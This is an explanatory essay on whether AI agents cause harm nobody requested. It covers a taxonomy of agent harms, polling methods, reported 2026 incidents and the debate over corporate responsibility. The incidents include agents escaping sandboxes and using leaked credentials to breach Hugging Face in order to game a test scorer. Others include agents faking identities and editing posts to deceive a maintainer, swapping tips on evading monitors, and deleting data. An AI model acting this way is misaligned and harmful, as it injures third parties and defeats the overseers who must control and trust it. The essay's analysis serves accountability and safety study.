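# Can AI agents cause harm that nobody asked for? What the public and practitioners believe, and how it shapes calls for regulation

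## What an AI agent is and what counts as acting beyond anticipated use

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. People use agents to write software, answer customers, book travel and sort email. During 2026 some agents also broke into computer systems, or changed other people's records, while working on tasks that did not call for it. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several cases, including the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

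Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about what causes these events. Some trace every such harm to a human decision, such as writing the instructions, granting the access or skipping the testing. Others think agents have begun to do things nobody decided on, and that better instructions alone will not stop this. Which view is right affects who should pay for the damage and what a law on agents should try to control.

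### How an agent works

Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. The model cannot open a web page or delete a file by itself, so engineers connect it to ordinary software, called the harness, that can. A person states a goal, and the harness passes it to the model with a list of available tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, for example to load a page. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model as new text. The model uses that result to write its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task is done, a preset limit ends it or a person steps in. The programmer Willison (2025) writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

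Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude reads each photo, identifies the vendor and the amount, chooses a category and files the claim. The expense system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude has no information about the cap, so it asks whether it may fetch the company's expense policy, and with permission it reads the policy and continues. The user's request didn't mention looking up the policy, and Claude added that step because the bill was flagged. Choosing new steps based on earlier results lets an agent get past obstacles its user didn't foresee, but it can also lead to actions the user would have forbidden.

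A chatbot given the same receipts could explain how to file them but would leave the filing to the user. This difference affects how each can cause harm. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, point out that chatbots mostly cause harm when a person acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code a chatbot wrote. An agent can run the code itself, so no person checks it first unless somebody adds that step.

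How an agent behaves depends on more than its model. Anthropic counts four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment (the files, sites and systems within reach). *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, collects evidence that the harness alone can change results a great deal. In one demonstration, the older model GPT-3.5 went from 48.1% to 95.1% on a set of coding problems once engineers put it in a loop that let it revise its work, overtaking the stronger GPT-4 answering in one attempt. People choose all four parts, but they do not choose in advance the sequence of actions the parts will produce together. Most of the argument about agents is over how much that matters.

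No sharp line separates agents from other AI systems. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the time of GPT-4, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree that depends on how complex the goal and the surroundings are, how well the system adapts, and how little supervision it needs. Staufer and colleagues needed a yes-or-no test for their index, so they required a system to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into parts (in practice, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions), be able to change things outside itself, and cope with vague instructions.

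Agents became common products in 2024 and 2025, when 24 of the 30 systems in the index launched or gained major agent features. In July 2025, OpenAI added an agent to ChatGPT that operates a web browser. In November, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw, a personal agent that people can set up for themselves. AFP's *OpenClaw's AI agent does everything, even social media* (2026) reports that it later gathered more than 150,000 endorsements within days on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

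Most of this use was fairly low-risk at the start of 2026, at least among one company's customers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls and found that almost half were for software engineering, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. In Anthropic's coding product, the typical stretch of unattended work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Claude itself classified the tool calls, and agents have become much more capable since, so these figures roughly describe an early stage of agent use.

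### Four ways a booking can go wrong

An ordinary request to an agent went wrong at an Australian gym in 2026. A member had set up OpenClaw, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to book classes that filled up quickly. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026), which dates the event to 30 April, the agent discovered that the gym's booking software did not properly check members' permissions. The software accepted bookings from outside the normal window and let one member cancel another's reservation. The agent booked its user into classes well beyond the permitted limit. Later, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the user asked to move up a waitlist, and the agent removed a stranger from the list. When the user told it to undo this, the agent replied that it could not restore the person's place.

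The same request, a place in a full class, can lead to harm in four different ways.

The simplest way an agent can cause harm is through misuse, as when a user tells it to remove someone from a list and it does. An outsider can also hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, and the agent may follow them. This technique is known as prompt injection. In both cases, a person wanted the harm and used the agent to cause it.

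An error is different because nobody wanted the result and it does nothing for the goal. The agent might book Tuesday instead of Thursday, or misread the page and cancel the user's own place. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake and ends up with an expensive, non-refundable plane ticket to Japan. They describe several parties who could have prevented this, so each can blame the others. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company deploying it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the ability to buy, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

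Another category is unapproved means, where the agent advances a legitimate goal by a route nobody would have agreed to. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, classed the gym case this way. It used the term "specification gaming", which means satisfying the letter of an objective through a shortcut or loophole that defeats its purpose. The agency and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand had already described the pattern in May, in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Their example is an agent that must keep a system running as much as possible, so it switches off security updates because they require a restart.

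The last possibility is an unassigned aim. Suppose the agent had booked the class and then begun copying itself onto the gym's servers for a purpose unrelated to the booking. This did not happen, and an unassigned aim would be hard to establish. An investigator would have to rule out that the agent was still pursuing its assigned goal, and nearly any strange action could turn out to be a step towards that goal. For example, an agent might copy itself elsewhere to keep trying for a place after its user's laptop shut down, which would be an unapproved means rather than an unassigned aim.

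Some real incidents are hard to classify. The AI Incident Database records that the agent removed the other member while testing whether cancellation worked, which looks more like an error if the agent did not expect the removal to go through. Axios describes a deliberate use of the flaw to move the user up the list, which would make the removal an unapproved means of gaining a place. The waitlist would look the same afterwards in both cases, so only a record of the agent's steps and any reasoning the model wrote down could help settle which it was.

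*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), sorts harms differently, mainly by who, if anyone, intends them. In misuse, the user intends the harm. In a mistake, the system does not know that its action will cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Unapproved means and unassigned aims can both fall under misalignment if the system "knew" they would cause harm, a word the paper uses very broadly, to include biases that a model picked up in training. Sorting harms by what people requested has a practical advantage over sorting them by what a system knew, because instructions leave a written record.

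Anticipated use is the range of actions that an agent's developer and user expected when they set it to work, and autonomous harm is harm from an action that no person requested or approved. Errors, unapproved means and unassigned aims can all produce autonomous harm. Whether they also fall outside anticipated use depends on how specifically we describe what people expected. The gym member surely did not foresee a stranger losing a place. But Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Tuquero that developers train some agents to be highly persistent, and the May guidance warned of loopholes three months before the gym case became news. People could have foreseen this kind of harm even though the details were unforeseen, and those who disagree about agents tend to emphasize one of these facts over the other.

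### Two views of the same agent

On the tool view, agents are software without goals of their own, and any harm they do comes from how people build, configure and use them. People are therefore responsible for both the harm and the remedy, which is to test agents better, narrow their permissions and make someone accountable for the result.

People who hold the emergent-autonomy view believe that capable agents choose means, and perhaps aims, that nobody gave them. They expect this to happen more as agents become more capable, so they think careful instructions and well-meaning users will not be enough to prevent it.

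The two sides agree that a person is to blame for misuse and that errors are product faults. They disagree about unapproved means. People who hold the tool view see the gym case as booking software with a missing check and a user who chose to let an agent use it. People who hold the emergent-autonomy view point out that no human considered cancelling a stranger's reservation, and that the agent came up with the idea and carried it out. Axios summarizes dozens of breaches by saying that humans set the objective while agents improvised the means. Both sides could accept that summary, though they would emphasize different parts of it.

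People disagree about whether AI agents can have aims that nobody assigned them. Willison writes that humans can form their own goals and intentions, and that AI agents "can do nothing of the sort". Shavit and colleagues likewise assume agents that pursue goals defined by humans. However, Willison considered saying in his definition of an agent that a user sets the goal, and left this out because in some products one model now sets the goal for another. A person still starts the process in these cases, but is further removed from the final action.

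Neither view requires believing that agents are conscious. Staufer and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop, and they warn that words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tuquero that agents are increasingly capable of pursuing their objectives and cause increasing harm as a result, but he also compared them to a chess program that beats him: "it's just a program pursuing its objectives."

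### How to read a survey about agents

Claims about what people believe rest on surveys, and how much a survey can support depends first on who answered it. In a representative sample, the pollster chooses respondents or weights their answers so that the group matches a population, such as all adults in the United States. A self-selected sample consists of whoever chose to reply, for example to a link on social media. People with strong opinions reply more often, and collecting more volunteers does not correct this bias. Surveys of practitioners, the people who research, build, deploy or secure AI systems for a living, are especially prone to this problem because there is no complete list of practitioners to sample from.

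For a random sample, the margin of error gives the range within which a figure would usually vary through the chance of who was picked. At the customary 95% level of confidence the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. With 1,000 people and an even split, that is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 0.031: roughly 3 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Subgroups do worse, so 250 members of one party inside that same poll have a margin of about 6 points.

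The difference between two polls carries the sampling error of both. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a tracking poll in which the share of American workers worried about the automation of their own type of work rose from 23% in 2021 to 31% in early 2025. Each wave had between 460 and 568 respondents. Even if both waves had only 460, the margin of error on the difference would be a little under 6 points, so the 8-point rise is probably real, though a 4-point rise would have been weak evidence of a change.

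The form of the question can matter more than any of this. A forced-choice question makes people pick one of several worries. If 60% say they fear people misusing AI more than AI acting on its own, nearly everyone might be alarmed by both, or hardly anyone by either. Finding out requires a separate question about each worry. The answer options also affect the results. Dreksler and colleagues report one 2023 survey in which 49% of Americans thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and another from the same year in which the largest group, 46%, expected equal amounts of harm and good. Quoting only the first makes public opinion seem much more settled than it is.

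People who answer survey questions about agents may not agree on what the word means. Willison collected 211 definitions from his Twitter followers and sorted them into 13 groups. He notes that business people often take "agent" to mean a replacement for an employee. A poll that does not explain the term mixes opinions about different things.

Finally, it helps to know who paid for a survey, because a sponsor can choose the topics, the wording and which results to publish, even if the responses are counted honestly. In a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 62% of respondents from 1,993 companies said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the figure, caution that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, but that margin does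 not measure either problem.

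## The incidents the argument turns on

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the intruders were its own agents, which had been taking a cybersecurity test. People on every side of the argument about autonomous harm cite this case and some smaller ones. None was misuse, because nobody wanted these victims harmed. In most, an agent either made an error or used means that nobody had approved, and for several the evidence does not show which.

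### The Hugging Face breach

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent must exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden text called the flag. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program under test away from outside systems. The agents could install software through an internal service but had no direct access to the internet. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

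Agents in earlier training runs had already got around both limits. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent left a note on the internal service on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file, and agents gradually came to use the service as a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed part of this at the time. OpenAI's technical report adds that on 27 June staff traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. On 4 July heavy agent activity crashed the service. Engineers rebuilt it, which erased the message board. The people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been using the board.

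Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new board and found another way to get online. On 10 July one of them found and shared Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private data and code. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face break-in while it was happening. Forlini (2026) reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an alert on OpenAI's own network led investigators to discover that its agents were responsible.

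*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best figures for the scale. Two of the investigators work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents (running copies of a model, each with its own task) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product. The investigators took no payment, but they had only six days on site, focused on 7 to 13 July, and let OpenAI remove non-public information. OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking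 incident* (2026).

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer. OpenAI had first said that they did it to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. However, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about it. The scorer that OpenAI actually used made no such check, and the attack did not raise the agents' scores. Many of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

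Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A few refused, including one that called it "clearly unethical". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it mapped what it could do.

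This is a case of unapproved means. OpenAI had assigned the goal of passing the test, but nobody had approved breaking into another company to do it. Some of the agents' behavior comes closer to pursuing an unassigned aim. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group, and Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the others. But the group's projects still mostly aimed at getting passing scores. OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini notes, so outsiders cannot compare what the agents did with exactly what OpenAI asked for.

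OpenAI had turned off several protections to measure the models' full capabilities. The models were less inclined to refuse hacking requests, and the filters that block dangerous activity in public products were off. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review that customers' agents have. OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold, and that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff over a day before the breach. The second estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI improved that monitor using what it learned from the incident.

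After the discovery, OpenAI shut down the test, locked away the research model and paused some training of models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

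### Other tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. All three occurred in exercises from Irregular, a company that builds security tests. Claude's task was to find a flag in what the prompts described as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The usual cyber safeguards were off, although the models had their normal safety training.

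- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. This began as an error about the target. In all four runs the model eventually recognized that the company was real and kept going, which makes the later part look more like unapproved means.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. This fits unapproved means if the model had reason to know that the site was real, and error if it did not.
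- **An internal research model** scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. This was an error.

Anthropic first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as people intend. It revised that view in September, mainly because of Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly recognized such signs for only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model's behavior barely changed. It gave up its original route only when a line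 of output stated that the host was live. Anthropic now describes "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", which moves the PyPI case towards unapproved means. It found no evidence that the model had an aim beyond the assigned exercises.

The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other parties' systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic's first search had missed this incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity. The model seems to have used unapproved means, though Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

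Other developers had similar accidents. On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner's error gave the model internet access (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). The partner was again Irregular. Mann identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Google later confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran (Willison, 2026). It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Without the reasoning of the Meta and Google models, it is hard to tell whether they mistook real systems for simulated ones or used means that nobody had approved.

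The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access, so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

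In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used these to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, AISI has found no resulting harm, and no agent broke out of its sandbox.

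AISI's agents were trying to solve the exercise, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone, so this was a case of unapproved means. A mistake in some prompts led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, but in other runs agents went out of scope even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, and it remains unsure when, if ever, the agents understood that their targets were real.

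### Harm outside the hacking tests

In all of these tests somebody had told an agent to hack something, but not in the Australian gym case, where an agent removed a stranger from the waitlist either as an unapproved way of doing its task or by mistake.

The deleted inbox was more clearly an error. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting her messages without asking, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. Yue called this a "rookie mistake" of her own. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, reports her explanation that she had tested the agent on a small dummy inbox, and that the real one was so large that the agent lost her instruction.

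ICAEW describes other errors of this kind. A coding agent took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Asked why, it produced a statement that it had violated every principle it had been given, though a model's later explanation is weak evidence of the cause. In December 2025, Google's Antigravity wiped the hard drive of a Greek photographer who wanted help sorting files. The *Financial Times* also reported that an Amazon agent had disrupted part of the company's cloud service for 13 hours that month. Amazon replied that a person had set the permissions wrongly and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem.

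In June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task breached the Medicare Statistics Portal, part of Australia's public health insurance system, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The agent used unapproved means, because the files were useful for the research but it had no permission to take them. The Australian public learned of the breach only in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). He considered the direct effects minor. Regulators have since opened inquiries into the AI companies.

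Fortune (2026) reported in September that a group of independent researchers, the Nightingale collective, had found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki. The agents used its pages to swap tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Researchers then traced agents to more sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and text-sharing pages where agents discussed a task about cancer statistics in Iowa, according to Fortune (2026). Using a stranger's website to get help with an assigned task is another example of agents using unapproved means.

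### Why the known cases do not give a rate

METR had begun collecting incidents before the July breach, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour within the task's bounds, and the highest covers resistance to people actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. An AI model then ranks the incidents within each tier.

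Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the record of its actions. METR counts only deliberate steps, so most of its incidents are closest to the use of unapproved means, and an error like the deleted inbox would not qualify.

METR's list can't be used to calculate a rate, because METR has neither a full count of incidents nor a count of all the occasions on which one could have happened. It picked 18 incidents because they were interesting from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Claude may misbehave more often than other models, or Anthropic may just publish more. The last two came from anonymous companies.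 METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. This is a realistic worry, since two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

The test reviews do report how many runs they examined, but their rates differ widely. Anthropic's first search found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. For Mythos 5 alone, it was 9 of 43, or about one in five. AISI gave every agent internet access and included failed attempts, while Anthropic looked for successful break-ins among runs where Claude might have got online. Neither figure measures how often an agent with its normal safeguards on will do harm during an ordinary task such as sorting email.

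## The view that agents are tools and their makers are responsible

Many engineers, lawyers and computer scientists saw the Hugging Face breach as an ordinary failure by a company. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that OpenAI had sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the breach. In her view, OpenAI finds it convenient to credit its models with autonomy or intent they don't have, because this excuses the company and makes its products look unstoppable.

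Other people who hold the tool view reason in much the same way. Their shared argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People set the goal that an agent pursues.
2. People decide what the agent can reach and which safeguards to switch on.
3. Precautions that engineers already knew about would have prevented the harm.
4. So people are responsible for the harm, and the remedy is for people to take those precautions.

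Hardly anyone denies that OpenAI set the goal and chose the safeguards. Most of the disagreement is about the precautions. The conclusion that OpenAI is responsible doesn't require anyone to have wanted or even imagined the harm, just as a driver who ignores worn-out brakes is responsible for the crash without having wanted it.

People who see agents as tools disagree about what agents can do. The strong version of the view is that an agent cannot do anything beyond what people use it for, because whatever it does follows from what they built and asked for. The weaker version is that agents can do things nobody expected, but only because people let them.

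### Why a language model makes unexpected plans

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport attributes the agents' behavior to how companies build them. A language model learns to produce text that could plausibly have appeared in its training data, and plausible text can be false or break human norms. An invented quotation from a chatbot is mostly an annoyance. But an agent's harness acts on what the model writes, so the same flaw affects what the agent does with powerful tools.

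Newport imagines asking a junior engineer to break into a test server. The engineer would never steal the answers instead, because they would understand that the point is to test the server. A language model might produce a plan to steal the answers because such a plan is plausible, perhaps after training on many riddles with unexpected solutions. Companies train models further to favor some kinds of output, but Newport considers this much too crude to give them a complicated sense of human norms.

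He compares using these agents to strapping a weedwhacker (a motorized garden trimmer) to a dog and hoping it will clear the yard. If the dog jumps the fence and damages the neighbors' cars, nobody says it has gone rogue, because dogs are unpredictable and it was foolish to attach something dangerous to one. This is the weaker form of the tool view, in which the owner is to blame even for harm nobody asked for.

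Newport thinks the problem is specific to agents that take their plans from language models. He points out that people don't have the same fears about Tesla's self-driving software, the protein-folding program AlphaFold or Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. But these systems have much narrower tasks. AlphaFold has no means of attacking a server, so its clean record is little evidence that its way of planning is safer.

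Unpredictability also doesn't explain why, as investigators later found, the great majority of agents on the message board at the time joined the attack. If it had been a random quirk, we might expect only a few to have tried it.

In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio points out that many agents can be a single model run many times. A thousand copies may catch an error that one would miss, but copies with the same training tend to converge on similar answers, so they may also all make the same error. He calls such a group a "stochastic flock", after "stochastic parrot", a name for a language model that repeats patterns from its training text.

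Salvaggio also describes how training can make a model persist. Developers give the model questions whose answers a program can check, and reward text that leads to the right answers. He argues that this favors long answers and words like "perhaps", which open further routes, over words like "nope", which close them. Outsiders can't easily check how much single words matter, but OpenAI did train its research model to be persistent. It then gave the model some tasks that no model had solved, removed the safeguards and left a route to the internet. Salvaggio grants that nobody ordered an attack on Hugging Face, but he compares the system to a pinball machine for words, whose builders have to know how its levers interact.

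Ann Dooms, a mathematician writing for VUB, a university in Brussels, blames the way models are scored in training. In reinforcement learning, a model proposes actions, a formula scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. The formula can only penalize what developers detect. They can examine each action before it happens, which takes computing power and time, or judge only the result, which reveals little about side effects. In practice they combine the two. An agent needs no malice to get a good result by a forbidden route, and if nobody notices, it still earns the reward.

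Dooms's account probably explains how agents could learn such habits better than it explains what they gained from attacking Hugging Face in July, since the attack did not raise their scores. Dooms also thinks that OpenAI needs a better reward function, and perhaps an entirely new way of developing agents, which complicates Khlaaf's claim that the basics would have been enough. Securing a sandbox is basic engineering, but training an agent not to exploit an unsecured one may still be a research problem.

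### Would ordinary precautions have been enough?

Several security experts thought better containment would have stopped or at least limited the breach. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off" (Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, said OpenAI should probably have cut the test off from the rest of the world. In the same article, Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that OpenAI had only just added monitoring that considers an agent's whole sequence of actions, which he thinks should be standard. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a Georgetown researcher, as saying "the front door was left open" on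 some of the other accounts the agents got into.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for this view in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They use OpenAI's disclosures to list the warnings that staff received before the breach. Besides the signs in May and June, an alert on 5 July showed that agents had gained administrator-level control of the internal software service. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the tests two days later. It confirmed on 20 July that its models were responsible, but did not find the last copy still running until 29 July. Nguyen and colleagues call such failures "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards that a company can answer for. They see no evidence that anyone lacked the means to control these agents.

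I think this timeline is better evidence for the tool view than any general claim about how language models work.

 The monitoring software did raise alarms, and people decided to carry on.

The timeline is weaker evidence about agents in general. Saxe acknowledged that he didn't know the details of OpenAI's set-up, and the agents needed some way to install software for the test, so cutting them off completely would have had drawbacks. Other cases involved people with fewer resources. The gym member who wanted a place in a class had no security team and had not switched off any safeguards. People who see agents as tools can still blame the missing check in the booking software, but then several parties share the responsibility, and none of them had the warnings that OpenAI had.

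### Can an agent act beyond its use?

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, stated the strong form of this view clearly when he told Scientific American, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Newport came close in his first post on the breach, in late July, when he wrote that getting around internet restrictions and hacking servers are exactly what systems built for this test are designed to do. Nguyen and colleagues also come close, holding that a model's outputs are simply the result of human processes and decisions. Khlaaf's denial that the models have any autonomy suggests this view too, although her argument about engineering does not depend on that denial.

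Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, disagreed with Woodward. He said hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task, and that "rogue" fits if it means behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, without any malicious goal. The agents' messages support his first point. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent that called the attack "outside intended scope" and then argued for continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

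Whether the strong form still holds depends on what "use" means. If it means whatever an agent's design and instructions led it to do, no incident could count against the claim. If it means anticipated use, the breach looks like a counterexample. The best reply is that some people did anticipate something like it. Newport cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that staff were unsurprised when one happened. But expecting that an agent might break out is different from setting it to work for that purpose.

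Most of the writers here hold the weaker form of this view, including Salvaggio and, in his later essay, Newport. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), says the word "rogue" unhelpfully describes a machine as if it were a person. He still worries about the incidents, including agents' impersonation of a wiki administrator.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026), an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, gives a more philosophical version of this view. It describes language models as "plot extenders", which continue a story from the inside and cannot step back to judge whether it has become absurd. A person whose plan keeps failing can question the plan, and by doing so takes responsibility for it. On this account, an agent that attacks a company to finish an impossible task shows the limits of its intelligence, and the plan never becomes its own. The few agents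 that refused to join the attack are a problem for this theory. Archer and Suhendra could answer that refusing is another way to continue the story, but then it is hard to see what behavior would prove them wrong.

### Who gains from talk of rogue agents

Khlaaf also charges that the language of autonomy serves the companies. Klonick, a law professor, makes this case most fully. She reads OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July as describing models so capable and determined that they escaped containment. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she writes. While preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI also brought Hugging Face into a program that offers the same models' defensive abilities. Klonick borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise them.

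Blaming the model can also help the company legally. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who begin by asking why a model misbehaved risk building the company's defense for it, because the question makes the harm look novel and unforeseeable. Dooms thinks that talking about models as if they were people shields technical mistakes from scrutiny, and Newport suggests that keeping the public "scared instead of angry" is good business.

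Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blames journalists, politicians and researchers for repeating company advertising. His example is an OpenAI engineering lead who told a security conference that the incident was a "watershed moment". He also points out that the independent investigators did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, which matters a great deal if the safeguards were the problem. But he overstates his case when he writes that the agents were coordinating as instructed, because OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone.

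Some people on social media went further and said the whole attack was a marketing stunt. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* calls this ridiculous, since OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up with law enforcement involved. Klonick also rejects the idea that OpenAI staged the breach. She claims only that the company described a real failure in the most flattering way.

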